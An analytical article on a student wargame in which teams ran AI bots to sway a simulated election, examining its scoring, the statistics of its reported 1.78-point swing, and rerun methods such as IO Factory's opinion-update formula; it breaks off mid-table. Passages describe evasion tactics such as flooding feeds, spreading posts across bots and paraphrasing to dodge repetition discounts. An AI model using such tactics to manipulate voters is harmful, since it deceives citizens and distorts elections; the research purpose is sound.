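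The daily.dev summary also mentions "closed-loop content optimization", which generally means that a program posts something, measures the response and uses the result to decide what to write next. Such a program optimises for whatever measure its builder chooses. Likes arrive within minutes, while changes in voting intention are much harder for a team to observe, so teams that automated this process had a strong practical reason to choose likes.

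### How the fourth-placed team won

CtN_QUT reached the final in fourth place, alongside teams from UNSW, the University of Melbourne and Swinburne University. In the last week of play, it had turned to undecided voters. It looked for them by reading posts and using sentiment analysis, software that estimates the attitude expressed in text. It then sent them positive and negative messages about social infrastructure and the candidates' credibility.

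The team told the judges that undecided voters had no clear loyalty, and that scepticism towards Hawthorne had "dropped drastically" in the final week. It concluded that lowering scepticism about a candidate can be a good strategy when misinformation floods a platform. Pearce also said that lowering scepticism could be "just as powerful as persuasion".

This was a more thoughtful approach than filling the homepage, and it makes sense to concentrate on undecided voters in a close election, but there is little evidence that it worked. All the other teams working for Hawthorne and the simulated Hawthorne himself were also posting that week, and any of them could have reduced the scepticism. Changes of opinion in the last week carried extra weight, so a successful late campaign should have scored well, yet CtN_QUT finished fourth. It may have started too late or reached too few citizens, or it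 may have won votes that the scoring rule shared among teams that had done less.

The organisers could find out by rerunning the election with only CtN_QUT's posts removed. If Hawthorne did clearly worse, the judges picked well.

A panel of judges can reward a good idea that a formula misses and mark down a team that simply found a loophole. But judges have to rely on what the teams tell them, and fluent presenters will do better than awkward ones. The August announcement described judging in terms of points on the platform and did not mention presentations. Future organisers should tell teams at the start how much points and presentations will each count, since a team that expects to explain its strategy to a panel has less reason to turn to spam.

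### Repairing the score

Vassar and colleagues propose giving weighted credit for lasting changes in citizens' attitudes and less credit for each additional post. They haven't yet reported a run that uses either rule.

Giving credit only for lasting changes would fix a fault in the original rule, which rewards switches that are soon reversed. Suppose that Tomas switches to Castillo on Monday, back to Hawthorne on Tuesday and to Castillo again on Wednesday. Each switch earns points for a team, so teams score three times for one changed vote. If a change had to last, say, three days to count, the first two switches would earn nothing.

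The delay would make the leaderboard less useful as feedback. It would also clash with the bonus for late changes, because there is no time to see whether a switch on the last day lasts. The simplest solution is to use the vote as the test for switches in the final days. A more serious problem is that whether Tomas stays with Castillo depends largely on what he reads next, so a team could protect its gains by continuing to flood his feed. Bystanders would also still benefit, since Team A would be rewarded for Team B's work after the three-day delay.

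Diminishing returns would reduce the reward for volume more directly. If points rose with the square root of a team's posts, for example, a team would have to post four times as much to double its points, and one with 10,000 posts would earn about a quarter as much as one with 168,000, instead of about 6%. The organiser would need to apply the rule to each team's total. If it applied to each account, teams would spread their posts evenly over 40 bots and lose far fewer points.

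Changing only the score would still let spam win votes, unless the update function also discounted repetition. Teams that cared about the leaderboard would write less, but any team that cared mainly about its candidate would keep flooding the platform, so the score would be an even worse guide to who had influenced the election. An organiser who wants quality to matter has to make the citizens and the trending algorithm favour it, as well as the score.

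The abstract of the organisers' paper describes the shift to high-volume posting as "mirroring real-world platform dynamics", while the limitations section treats it as a design fault. Either view is reasonable, depending on what the game is for. A game about how platforms encourage spam should probably keep the engagement score and report the shift as a result, whereas a game about how well AI can persuade should drop that score. Using one leaderboard for both purposes made the outcome hard to interpret. The planned defensive phase, in which teams would earn points for catching rival bots, might help with either purpose, since a bot that posts every ten minutes should be easy to catch.

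None of these changes would measure what each team contributed. The most direct way to measure this is to rerun the election without one team at a time and see how far the vote moves. Doing this for all 42 scoring teams would take a lot of computation, because each rerun has to simulate four weeks of activity by 4,000 citizens. Doing it for only the four finalists would take four reruns, or several times that many to separate a team's effect from chance, and would give the judges better evidence than the teams' own accounts.

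Day of AI Australia's *On the Fence*, a newer game for schools, uses a blunter limit of three AI agents per team. The game, which is "powered by" Capture the Narrative, was open to students in Years 7 to 10, and its competition was scheduled for 2 to 13 November 2026. Teams try to influence the animals of Coolabah Creek, who vote on whether to adopt a new health product or stay with higher-quality feed. If each of a team's three agents posts once and likes the other two agents' posts, they produce six likes, compared with 1,560 for a full team in Kingston. But agents still score points "through their activity", so teams have a reason to keep them busy.

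## Measuring the swing by rerunning the election without bots

The organisers calculated the 1.78-point swing by comparing the vote count from the election the students competed over with the count from a rerun in which, Pearce told UNSW, they removed "all of the content that the teams had generated". The teams' scores were not used in the calculation. It is hard to decide how much of the difference to attribute to the bots, because two runs of a simulation like this can produce different results even when nobody interferes.

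### Two vote counts, 71 votes apart

Hawthorne won 51.28% of the vote with the bots present and 49.5% in the rerun without them, a drop of 1.78 points. Castillo won the rerun with 50.5%. The organisers published only percentages, but if exactly 4,000 citizens voted, the counts were as follows.

| | With the teams' posts | Without them | Effect of the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawthorne | 2,051 (51.28%) | 1,980 (49.5%) | +71 |
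| Castillo | 1,949 (48.72%) | 2,020 (50.5%) | −71 |
| Winner's lead | 102 votes | 40 votes | |

The swing is therefore a net change of 71 votes, expressed as a change in one candidate's share, which is how Australians usually report swings. Americans more often report the gap between the candidates, which changed by twice as much, from a 1-point Castillo lead to a Hawthorne lead of about 2.6 points. Comparing Kingston with another election requires knowing which measure the other source uses.

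Pearce's earlier figure of 1.7% seems to come from the same rerun. The vote shares UNSW published after the final already give 1.78, so Pearce probably dropped the last digit.

### Moving votes and changing the winner

The bots could move votes without changing the winner, and whether they changed the winner depended on how close the race was without them. Castillo won the rerun by 40 votes. If 21 of her supporters, about half of one per cent of the electorate, had voted for Hawthorne instead, he would have won both elections, and the organisers would have had to report that the bots increased his lead.

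A shift of 1.78 points towards Hawthorne changes the winner only if his share without bots is between 48.22% and 50%. If he had started on 48%, the same shift would have taken him to 49.78% and he would still have lost. The organisers acknowledged in their Open Forum article that Hawthorne's win was "very marginal".

The change of winner comes from the same 71 votes, so it isn't extra evidence that the bots were powerful. An error of just over half a point in the rerun would undo the change of winner.

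### One rerun

A rerun is the right kind of comparison because it tests how the same voters would vote without the bots. In a real election, researchers can count fake accounts and follow the polls, but they can't rerun the vote without those accounts. Comparing Kingston's first weekly poll with its final vote would have been much weaker, because the debates, the news and the citizens' own conversations could also have changed votes over the four weeks.

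The organisers haven't explained exactly how they reran the election, and there are at least two possibilities. They could have started the month again and had the citizens and journalists write new posts and stories, which would also remove the bots' indirect effects, such as news stories based on their hashtags. Or they could have replayed the original month with the teams' posts deleted, in which case citizens might still have read replies to posts that no longer existed. They wrote that they "simulated the election again", which sounds more like a fresh start. But in a fresh start, everything after the first missing post can turn out differently, partly by chance.

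The published accounts all describe a single rerun. Neither Pearce nor his colleagues have reported a second, though his remark that "if we run the election without competitor bots, Marina wins" could be read as describing a result that came up every time. The July 2026 paper by Vassar and colleagues mentions neither the rerun nor the swing, perhaps because it is about teaching and the survey of players. The game's best-known result has therefore appeared only in press articles and interviews, with no description of the method.

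Relying on one run is a common weakness in this field. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) calls it "a critical limitation" of earlier work, because chance events early in a run can change the rest of it.

### How far apart two runs could land by chance

Kingston's update function works with probabilities, and an LLM usually writes something slightly different each time, so two reruns without bots would be unlikely to both give Castillo exactly 2,020 votes. Judging whether 71 votes is a large difference requires knowing how much two runs differ by chance alone.

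The organisers haven't published that figure, but a crude model gives a starting point. Suppose each of the 4,000 citizens decides by tossing a coin, independently of everyone else. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is then:

one run's vote share: √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 4,000) = 0.79 percentage points

the gap between two runs: √2 × 0.79 = 1.12 percentage points

The gap between the two runs varies more than a single result because both runs contribute chance error. The reported swing of 1.78 is about 1.6 standard deviations of the gap. Two runs with no real difference would differ by at least that much, in either direction, about 11% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.11).

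Most social scientists would call that suggestive but inconclusive. The gap would have had to be about 2.2 points, or 88 votes, to pass the conventional 5% threshold. On the same assumptions, the result is compatible with a true effect anywhere from 0.4 points in Castillo's favour to 4 points in Hawthorne's. The result also doesn't show that the bots had no net effect, and 1.78 points is still the best single estimate.

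The evidence that the bots changed the winner is weaker. If runs varied as much as the coin-toss model implies, Hawthorne would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of winning a second rerun without bots.

### Why the real variation could be smaller or larger

Each citizen of Kingston has a fixed profile with an initial political alignment, so their votes are less random than coin tosses. A firm Castillo supporter might vote for her in 99 runs out of 100, and citizens like that add very little chance variation.

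Suppose some citizens vote differently between two reruns without bots by chance, and each is equally likely to switch in either direction. Most of these changes cancel out, and the standard deviation of the net gap, in votes, is the square root of the number of citizens who changed. In the coin-toss model half the electorate changes, and the square root of 2,000 is about 45 votes, the same 1.12 points as before. If fewer citizens change, 71 votes becomes harder to explain as luck.

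| Citizens voting differently by chance | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance of a gap of 71 votes or more |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 votes | Under 0.001% |
| 500 | 22 votes | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 32 votes | 2.5% |
| 2,000 (coin tosses) | 45 votes | 11% |
| 500, in groups of ten that move together | 71 votes | 32% |

If only 500 citizens were changeable and they decided independently, the organisers' result would be very strong evidence of a net effect. In the last row, the same 500 citizens change in groups of ten, and a gap as large as the reported one would occur by chance in about a third of comparisons.

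Citizens in Kingston read each other's posts, share a homepage and get their news from two journalists, so they influence one another and some are likely to move in groups. If a journalist happens to pick up a damaging rumour about Castillo in one run but writes about the weather in another, thousands of citizens could read the rumour, and many of those it affected would move in the same direction. Adding more citizens wouldn't average this out, because they would all be reading the same newspaper.

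However, interaction can also make differences smaller. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* using the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. They described the same character to an LLM in two ways and measured how much its rate of cooperation changed. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the average change was 27 percentage points against opponents that followed fixed rules, but 75 points when two copies of the model played each other. Interaction also magnified the difference for a Claude model and a Gemini model, but reduced it for DeepSeek.

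The experiment changed the wording on purpose, so it doesn't measure chance variation, but a chance difference can spread in the same way when one character's unusual choice becomes part of what the next character reads. Which models play Kingston's citizens may affect whether such differences grow or shrink. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) warns more generally that without robustness checks, a simulated outcome may reflect arbitrary choices of model, prompt or character profile.

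The similarity of LLM characters also has an unclear effect on how much the runs differ. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 studies and found that, in those that checked, LLM characters usually varied less than people do. Characters who behave predictably should make the runs more alike. But if thousands of them are swayed by the same kind of story, one chance headline could shift them all at once, making the runs differ more.

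The election with bots may also have been less repeatable than the one without. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, ran a simulated influence campaign 13 times with the campaign's accounts and 13 times without them. In their simulation of a campaign against public institutions, the spread of citizens' opinions varied about ten times as much from run to run when the campaign was present (a standard deviation of 0.349, against 0.036). In a second simulation, with different topics, it varied only twice as much. The spread of opinions isn't a vote share, so these ratios can't be applied directly to Kingston, but they are a reason not to assume that chance affected both of its elections equally.

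The organisers could easily narrow this down by rerunning the election without bots once more and counting how many citizens voted differently from the first rerun. That count would show roughly which of the first four rows of the table fits Kingston. They would need several more reruns to find out whether citizens move in groups. Repeating the election with bots is harder, because it took place once, with live teams who changed their tactics as they went. The organisers could play back the teams' recorded posts, but many of the bots' replies would no longer match what the citizens had written.

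### The weekly polls

The polls held during the campaign can't settle the matter, because each one questioned only 357 citizens. For a random sample of that size in a close race, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 357) = 5.2 percentage points

The margin of error falls to just under 5 points after allowing for the sample being about 9% of the electorate. The margin on the gap between the two candidates is twice as large, about 10 points. A poll showing Hawthorne ahead of Castillo by 53% to 47% would therefore have been quite compatible with Castillo leading among all voters.

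If Hawthorne's real support had been 51.28% throughout, as on election night, about three polls in ten would still have shown Castillo ahead, and her teams would have collected the bonus for leading. Sampling alone would typically make two polls taken a week apart differ by 3 or 4 points, about twice the swing the organisers were trying to detect.

Kingston's polls were part of the wargame's story, and noisy polls are realistic, but they may also have been one way that random variation spread through the simulation. A sample that happened to favour Castillo could put her ahead, a journalist could write about her momentum, and citizens could react to the article even though nobody's support had changed beforehand.

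The organisers could measure the swing without sampling because their software recorded every citizen's preferred candidate. They could count all 4,000 at the end of each week, in both runs, with almost no effort. Those weekly totals would help show whether the bots or chance produced the swing. If the gap between Hawthorne's support with and without bots had grown steadily, that would suggest that a sustained campaign was working, though a lucky early story could also produce a widening gap. If the two totals had crossed several times before ending 71 votes apart on election night, chance would seem the better explanation.

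### What the rerun took away

Even if the organisers could rule out chance, the 1.78 points would measure the combined effect of removing several things. The students were running two opposed campaigns, and of the 42 teams that scored, 23 worked for Castillo and 19 for Hawthorne. Removing all the teams' content would also have removed the posts from their human-run accounts.

The swing towards Hawthorne is more puzzling because Castillo had about a fifth more active teams. Even without the four finalists, Castillo had 20 teams and Hawthorne had 18. Hawthorne's teams may have posted more or targeted voters better, or some of Castillo's teams may have put voters off. The organisers could show whether Hawthorne's teams posted more by publishing the number of posts for each side. Until they do, the swing against the side with more teams is also a reason to consider seriously that it was due to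 chance.

The rerun also removed about 60% of the posts on the platform. That could change an election even if the bots persuaded nobody on balance, because bot posts displace other posts. If a citizen reads 20 posts picked at random, about 12 come from bots. Without the bots, the citizen either reads about 12 more posts by other citizens and public figures or reads fewer posts.

An invented example shows how this could produce a swing. Suppose the candidates start level and each citizen reads 900 posts during the campaign, about 32 a day. Citizens' views follow the simple model of the update function described earlier, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching after each opposing post. Of the posts from ordinary accounts, 55% favour Castillo, while the bots' posts are split evenly between the candidates.

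| | Posts read that favour Hawthorne | Hawthorne's expected vote |
|---|---|---|
| Without bots | 45% | 47.0% |
| With bots, evenly split | 48% | 48.8% |

The difference is 1.78 points, the same as the reported swing. Hawthorne loses both elections because the example starts level, but his vote rises even though both sides have the same number of bots. The bots help him only by diluting a conversation that was going against him. In this imaginary country, the bots would have moved votes, but it would be misleading to say that Hawthorne's bots out-argued Castillo's.

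If citizens read less when the bots are gone, their views would also have fewer chances to change, so the result would stay closer to the alignments the organisers gave them at the start. Castillo's 50.5% might then reflect those starting profiles more than how the campaign would have gone. The organisers could check this by publishing each candidate's support on the first day.

Three reruns would help to separate these effects. In one, the organisers could remove only Castillo's teams, and in another only Hawthorne's. In the third, they could replace every bot post with one about fishing or football, which would keep the platform as crowded but remove the propaganda. Each rerun would need repeating to account for chance.

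Some of these reruns might well suggest that the bots had more effect than the published figure does. Suppose that Hawthorne's teams would have gained him 10 points if they had been unopposed, and that Castillo's teams took back 8.22 of them. The net swing would be 1.78 points, the same as if the two sides had moved 2 points and 0.22 points. In the first case hundreds of citizens would have changed their votes because of the bots, and a team with no opponents could have won easily. This possibility is the best argument for the organisers' view that the danger is serious, and they probably already have some of the data to test it. The same citizens took part in both elections, so the organisers could count how many voted for Hawthorne only when the bots were there and how many only when they weren't. This would show how many changes in each direction produced the net difference of 71 votes.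 Some citizens would have changed their votes by chance, so the organisers would need to compare the count with one from two reruns without bots.

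## Separating the effect of bots from chance with repeated runs

One rerun couldn't show whether the bots or chance had moved Kingston's 71 votes, because nobody knew how much two runs of the same election would differ. Repeating the election many times, with and without the bots, would show which it was. Other researchers have done this with simulated influence campaigns, and wargame organisers could copy much of their method.

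### Matched runs

Both simulations in a matched pair start with the same citizens, who hold the same opinions and follow the same accounts, but only one includes the campaign. Any difference at the end must come from the campaign or from chance.

Matching can also reduce the part that comes from chance. If *X* is a candidate's vote share with the bots and *Y* is the share without them, then:

variance of (*X* − *Y*) = variance of *X* + variance of *Y* − 2 × covariance of *X* and *Y*

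The covariance measures how much the two results rise and fall together. If the paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be for unrelated runs, so an organiser needs half as many runs for the same precision.

In practice the correlation often fades quickly. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using models of disease. Most simulations take their random numbers from a single long list, and a "seed" determines what is on it. Two runs with the same seed proceed identically until something happens in only one of them, which in Kingston could be the first bot post. A citizen who read that post would use up a random number in deciding whether to change their mind, and every later decision in the country could then get a different number than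 in the other run.

Klein and colleagues give each type of decision its own list of random numbers and each individual a fixed place on that list, so the same person gets the same random number for a given decision in both runs. This cut the number of runs needed more than tenfold in some of their applications. A wargame could use this method for its update function, but the citizens' LLMs would still write different posts once they had read different things.

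### Why the number of voters doesn't help

A wargame produces thousands of votes and millions of posts, but each run is only one independent result. Treating the votes or posts as independent evidence is a mistake that statisticians call pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes the same mistake in research on computer networks, where someone simulates a million data packets in one run and calculates the error as if they had a million independent results.

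Simulated citizens are not independent because they affect one another. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, measured this with groups of eight copies of one LLM. Each copy received a private briefing on a budget decision. Some groups then talked for 30 rounds, while others didn't talk. Every copy also took a short personality questionnaire before and after. Answers shifted about 0.18 points more per personality trait in the groups that had talked. The difference is small, but it means that the conversations also affected answers unrelated to the budget. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population counts as a single result.

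Whether a result looks statistically significant can depend on what counts as one data point. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a campaign for a political candidate with 10 campaign accounts and 40 ordinary ones, and ran each version three times. They gave no significance tests for how often the campaign accounts re-shared one another's posts, because three data points per version were too few. For the similarity of the accounts' posts, however, they compared pairs of posts and reported *p* < 0.001 for a rise from 0.89 to 0.90. Those posts came from the same three runs per version, and one run in which the accounts happened to settle on a slogan could have produced a rise that small.

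Comparing three runs with bots to three without can't give a statistically significant result at the usual 0.05 level, even if the bot campaign works every time. There are only 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2 in 20, or 0.10. With five runs of each kind, there are 252 ways to divide the results, and the smallest possible *p*-value falls to 0.008.

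### Five runs per condition

The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of *s*, and an organiser does *n* runs with the bots and *n* unmatched runs without them, the standard error of the gap between the two averages is:

*s* × √(2 ÷ *n*)

In the coin-toss model of Kingston, *s* is 0.79 percentage points. The standard error is 1.12 points with one run of each kind and 0.50 points with five, so five times as much computing reduces it by slightly more than half. Halving it again would take 20 runs of each kind.

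The organiser also has to estimate *s* from the runs, which widens the margin of error when there are few of them. The table allows for this in both the coin-toss model and a less favourable case. In the second case, 500 citizens vote differently by chance between any two runs and switch in groups of ten, so *s* is 1.25 points.

| Runs per condition | 95% margin on the swing, coin tosses | 95% margin, citizens moving in groups |
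|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±1.2 points | ±1.8 points |
| 10 | ±0.7 | ±1.2 |
| 20 | ±0.5 | ±0.8 |
| 80 | ±0.25 | ±0.4 |

An average swing of 1.78 points across five runs of each kind would have been clearly distinguishable from zero in the first case but not quite in the second. The table has no row for one run per condition because a single result can't show how much results vary. Krishnamachari recommends at least ten runs and considers 30 comfortable.

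An organiser with a fixed budget might do better to simulate a smaller country more times. If citizens decide independently, ten runs with 400 citizens give an average as precise as one run with 4,000, and also show how much the results vary between runs. If one headline can sway the whole country, the ten small runs give a more precise average, because each has its own headlines. But a country can be too small, since the 39 accounts whose quick likes put a post on Kingston's homepage would equal about 10% of the voters in a country of 400.

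### How IO Factory works

Olejnik and colleagues built IO Factory around matched runs and published its rule for how opinions change. IO Factory is probably the best available example to follow when designing a wargame that has to produce evidence.

Each civilian in the population has a persona, an account and a place in a network of followers. Runs with a campaign also include campaign accounts, which look like ordinary users but receive private instructions. A hidden manager, also run by an LLM, writes those instructions and never posts. The manager receives summaries of how the civilians' opinions are moving, which gives it an advantage over real operators, who can't observe their audience's opinions directly. Kingston's teams had only weekly polls and a leaderboard.

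The campaign has ten phases. The campaign accounts study the population, draft their narratives and establish a presence before they publish anything. They then post, relay one another's material, join the civilians' conversations and amplify what they have started, then go quiet while the material circulates. The manager assesses progress and can send the campaign back to an earlier phase. The last phase is an evaluation. Runs without a campaign follow the same sequence with no campaign accounts and no manager.

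A post has to pass through several steps before it can change an opinion:

1. A campaign account proposes a post, and the software checks that the current phase allows it.
2. The platform publishes the post, and its feed or search rules show it to some civilians.
3. When a civilian encounters the post, the software records an exposure.
4. An LLM acting as a judge reads the post and rates its relevance, direction and persuasiveness, along with its own confidence in the reading.
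5. A formula turns those ratings into a change in the civilian's opinion, which may be zero.

Keeping these steps separate means that a campaign can't get credit for posts that nobody saw.

### The update formula

Each opinion is a number from 0 to 10. After an exposure, it changes by:

Δ = *p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*

Suppose a civilian's trust in public institutions is 6.00, and they see a post accusing the tax office of corruption for the second time. All values below are invented.

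| Factor | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | How persuasive the judge rated the post | 0.6 |
| *τ* | How far this civilian trusts the account that posted it | 0.5 |
| *u* | How readily this civilian changes opinion | 1.0 |
| *r* | Weight for repetition | 0.5 |
| *λ* | Update rate that the researchers set for this subject | 0.5 |
| *d* | Direction in which the post pushes | −1 |
| *γ* | The judge's confidence in its reading | 0.8 |

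Multiplying these gives −0.06, so the civilian's trust falls to 5.94. If a change would take an opinion below 0 or above 10, the software stops it at the limit.

The repetition weight has its own formula:

*r* = the larger of *ρ*ₘᵢₙ and *ρ*ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of times the civilian has already seen the same item, *ρ* sets how quickly repetition weakens the item's effect, and *ρ*ₘᵢₙ is a floor. In the example, *ρ* is 0.5, the floor is 0.1 and *n* is 1, so the second viewing has half the effect of the first. But the discount applies only to repeats of the same item. A campaign can avoid it by having an LLM write one accusation in ten different ways, so flooding the platform with paraphrases could still work well.

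Because the factors multiply, a post from an account the civilian doesn't trust at all has no effect, however persuasive it is. The formula also leaves out forgetting, so a civilian who reads nothing more about the tax office will distrust it just as much a month later.

### Directional lift and the results

Olejnik and colleagues measure a campaign's effect as directional lift. This is the change in the civilians' average opinion during the run with the campaign, minus the change during the matched run without it. It is positive if the extra movement went the way the campaign wanted. In symbols:

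*L* = *q* × [(*A*ₑₙ𝒹 − *A*ₛₜₐᵣₜ) − (*B*ₑₙ𝒹 − *B*ₛₜₐᵣₜ)]

*A* is the average opinion in the run with the campaign and *B* the average in the run without it. The sign *q* is +1 if the campaign was meant to raise the opinion and −1 if it was meant to lower it. If average trust fell from 6.0 to 5.5 with a campaign against public institutions and to 5.8 without one, the lift would be 0.3.

The researchers tested two campaigns. One promoted both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other tried to lower trust in public institutions. They ran 13 matched pairs of simulations for each campaign, one with the campaign and one without. Every run had 10,000 civilians, and the runs with a campaign also had 1,000 campaign accounts.

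| Campaign goal | Directional lift (0 to 10 scale) | Exposures that changed an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% |

All three lifts had *p*-values below 0.001. If a campaign had no effect, each pair would be equally likely to favour it or go against it, and the chance of all 13 pairs going the same way would be 2 in 8,192, or about 0.02%. Tripling that to allow for three tests still leaves it below 0.1%. To get *p*-values this low, all or nearly all of the pairs must have moved in the campaign's favour.

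The average effects are modest, between 1% and 3% of the scale. In the public institutions campaign, the measure of opinion spread rose from 3.87 without the campaign to 4.71 with it, so some civilians must have moved much further than others. About half of the civilians had a recorded interaction with a campaign account.

The lifts in opinion of Russia and of eating insects were almost equal, but civilians posted more about Russia. By the end, about 2.9% of their measured posts concerned trust in Russia and only 1.0% concerned eating insects. Judged by mentions alone, the Russian campaign would have looked nearly three times as successful.

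Olejnik and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100,000 civilians to check that the software could handle it. They took their evidence from the smaller runs because they had repeated only those.

### Precise results that depend on the rule

Olejnik and colleagues write that the results "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness". Low *p*-values make it very unlikely that chance produced the lift inside IO Factory, but they can't show whether the formula resembles a person.

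The researchers set the update rate, *λ*, before the run. Halving it would roughly halve the lift in every pair but hardly change the *p*-values, because the test depends on how consistently the pairs agree, not on the size of the effect. A campaign's lift could therefore be 0.3 or 0.003 with the same statistical significance.

The judge is another possible source of error. The only model named for the reported runs is Gemma 4 31B, so the same model apparently wrote the campaign's posts and rated how persuasive they were. If it favors its own style of argument, it will do so in all 13 pairs, and repeating the runs will make the biased result look more certain.

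Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026) argue in *When is Enough Enough?* that significance tests are unsuitable for simulations altogether. A larger sample takes money and effort in an experiment on people, but a researcher can usually make any real difference in a simulation significant, however tiny, by running it for another week. Their argument goes a little too far for wargames, where a four-week election with thousands of LLM citizens is expensive and the usual problem is too few runs. But they are right that when runs are cheap, a small *p*-value mostly reflects how many runs the researcher did.

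### A simulation with two opposing campaigns

IO Factory's campaigns had no opponents, while Kingston's had opponents from the first day. Nasim and Fay (2026) covered both situations in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*. They took eight factual claims, some false, some disputed and some well supported, and tested each with no campaign, a campaign for it, a campaign against it, and both campaigns. Each of these conditions had 16 to 20 runs, matched by network, personas and starting opinions. Each run had 30 LLM characters, who rewrote their opinions every round after reading the accounts they followed. Each campaign was limited to 250 message deliveries. After each run, a separate model converted the written opinions into numbers from −1 to +1.

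One of the disputed claims was that social media is a main cause of the recent rise in teenagers' mental health problems. Each campaign alone moved the average opinion by about 0.05 in its own direction, and when both ran together, the effects cancelled almost exactly. A researcher who had run only the two campaigns together would have concluded that neither had any effect. Kingston's net swing could likewise be the difference between larger, opposing effects.

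Even in runs without a campaign, opinions drifted towards rejecting false claims and accepting well-supported ones. On the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, this drift accounted for about two fifths of the change in runs where both sides campaigned.

In the campaign on that claim, the LLM that was supposed to promote the link argued against it in 97% of its messages, so the characters heard from two campaigns debunking the same falsehood. Role labels alone would have hidden this. Kingston's candidates are fictional, so there are fewer facts for an LLM to defend, but it could still soften or refuse to write some of a team's propaganda. Organisers should check what the bots wrote before attributing a result to their side.

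Nasim and Fay then replaced the LLM characters with a numerical rule and replayed the same message deliveries to the same recipients. Under this rule, both sides did best by saving their messages for the end of the campaign, and this held in every statistical resampling of the runs. With LLM characters, no single schedule was best for both sides, because the campaign for the claim gained most when the two sides posted at different times. The numerical rule also pulled opinions back towards their starting points, which erased almost all of the campaigns' effect within eight quiet rounds. Most of the effect on LLM characters lasted.

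Two well-replicated simulations would therefore lead to opposite recommendations about when a real campaign should spend its money. More runs would make each simulation's result more precise without resolving the disagreement.

### A checklist for rerunning a wargame

A full set of reruns for Kingston might include five versions of the election: both campaigns, neither, each one alone, and neutral posts in place of propaganda. Running each version ten times on each of two LLMs would make 100 elections, and the citizens would write about 470 million posts. An organiser who can't run that many should start by repeating the version without bots.

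1. Save the starting state. Record every citizen's profile, the follower network, the software settings and the random seed before anyone posts, and start each matched pair from the same copy. Use several starting populations if possible, as Nasim and Fay did with 20, because a result from one population may depend on its particular citizens. Ask teams to hand in their bots' code as well, so that the bots can respond to whatever the citizens write in a new run.

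2. Choose the number of runs before looking at the results. Ten matched pairs is a reasonable minimum. With five, even unanimous agreement gives a *p*-value of 0.06 when the test depends only on which way each pair moved. Lofgren and colleagues suggest an alternative for cheaper simulations, which is to do at least 30 runs and continue until the variance of the outcome settles down. For matched runs, that means the variance of the difference within pairs. Stopping as soon as the bots appear to have won would bias the result.

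3. Run each side's campaign alone, as well as both together and neither. Publish the result of every run, including any in which the bots' side lost ground.

4. Keep the volume of content equal. IO Factory's comparison doesn't do this, because removing 1,000 campaign accounts also removes everything they post. Replacing propaganda with neutral posts helps, but it is better to equalise how often citizens see the posts. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) describes a test of whether a message works better when it comes from four sources instead of one. Both versions delivered exactly the same number of views, and the four sources had no reliable advantage. Without that control, extra reach could have looked like the power of coordination.

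5. Repeat the main comparison with a second LLM playing the citizens. Researchers often assume that the prompt controls a character's behaviour and that the model is interchangeable, an assumption that *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) challenges. Zheng and colleagues tried five more models and found that conversation shifted the answers in the same direction on average in all of them, though by uneven amounts. Olejnik and colleagues have run IO Factory with other models too, but only to show that it works, and they recommend that future studies compare models as standard. If Kingston's swing changed direction with a new model, the organisers would have to report it as a property of the model they had used.

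## Checking whether simulated voters behave like real ones

Rerunning Kingston's election a hundred times would show how reliably bots sway LLM-driven citizens, but not whether the same posts would sway real people. That requires comparing how the simulated citizens and real people respond to the posts. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, borrow a standard for this from older work on simulation. A model has "operational validity" if its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose.

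Simulated voters can resemble real ones in how they talk, which opinions they hold, or how their opinions change after they read something. Only tests of how opinions change can directly show whether a simulated swing is realistic, because a swing consists of those changes. Kingston's simulated citizens could write convincing posts and hold a realistic mix of views, yet still switch candidates ten times as readily as real people do.

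### Believable behaviour

Researchers at first judged LLM characters mainly by whether they seemed believable. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a virtual town, Smallville, with 25 such characters. After two simulated days, the researchers asked the characters who was running for mayor, whether there was a Valentine's Day party, and whom they knew. The characters had formed many new relationships, and only 6 of their 453 answers about knowing one another were hallucinated. These results show that the town was coherent, but not that gossip spreads there as it does among people.

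Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations with interacting LLM characters. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective validation, such as somebody's impression that the behaviour looked right, and in some studies the judge was another LLM. Such impressions can miss exaggerated behaviour. In one of the simulations, agents tended to follow an early like or dislike on a Reddit comment more strongly than people do, but an observer would probably still have found this realistic. If Kingston's citizens behave in the same way, 39 quick likes from a team's bots influenced them more than they would influence people on a real platform.

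### Survey answers and election results

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 American adults individually. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, then completed surveys, economic games and experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again. The researchers gave an LLM varying amounts of information about each person and asked it to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would.

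| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
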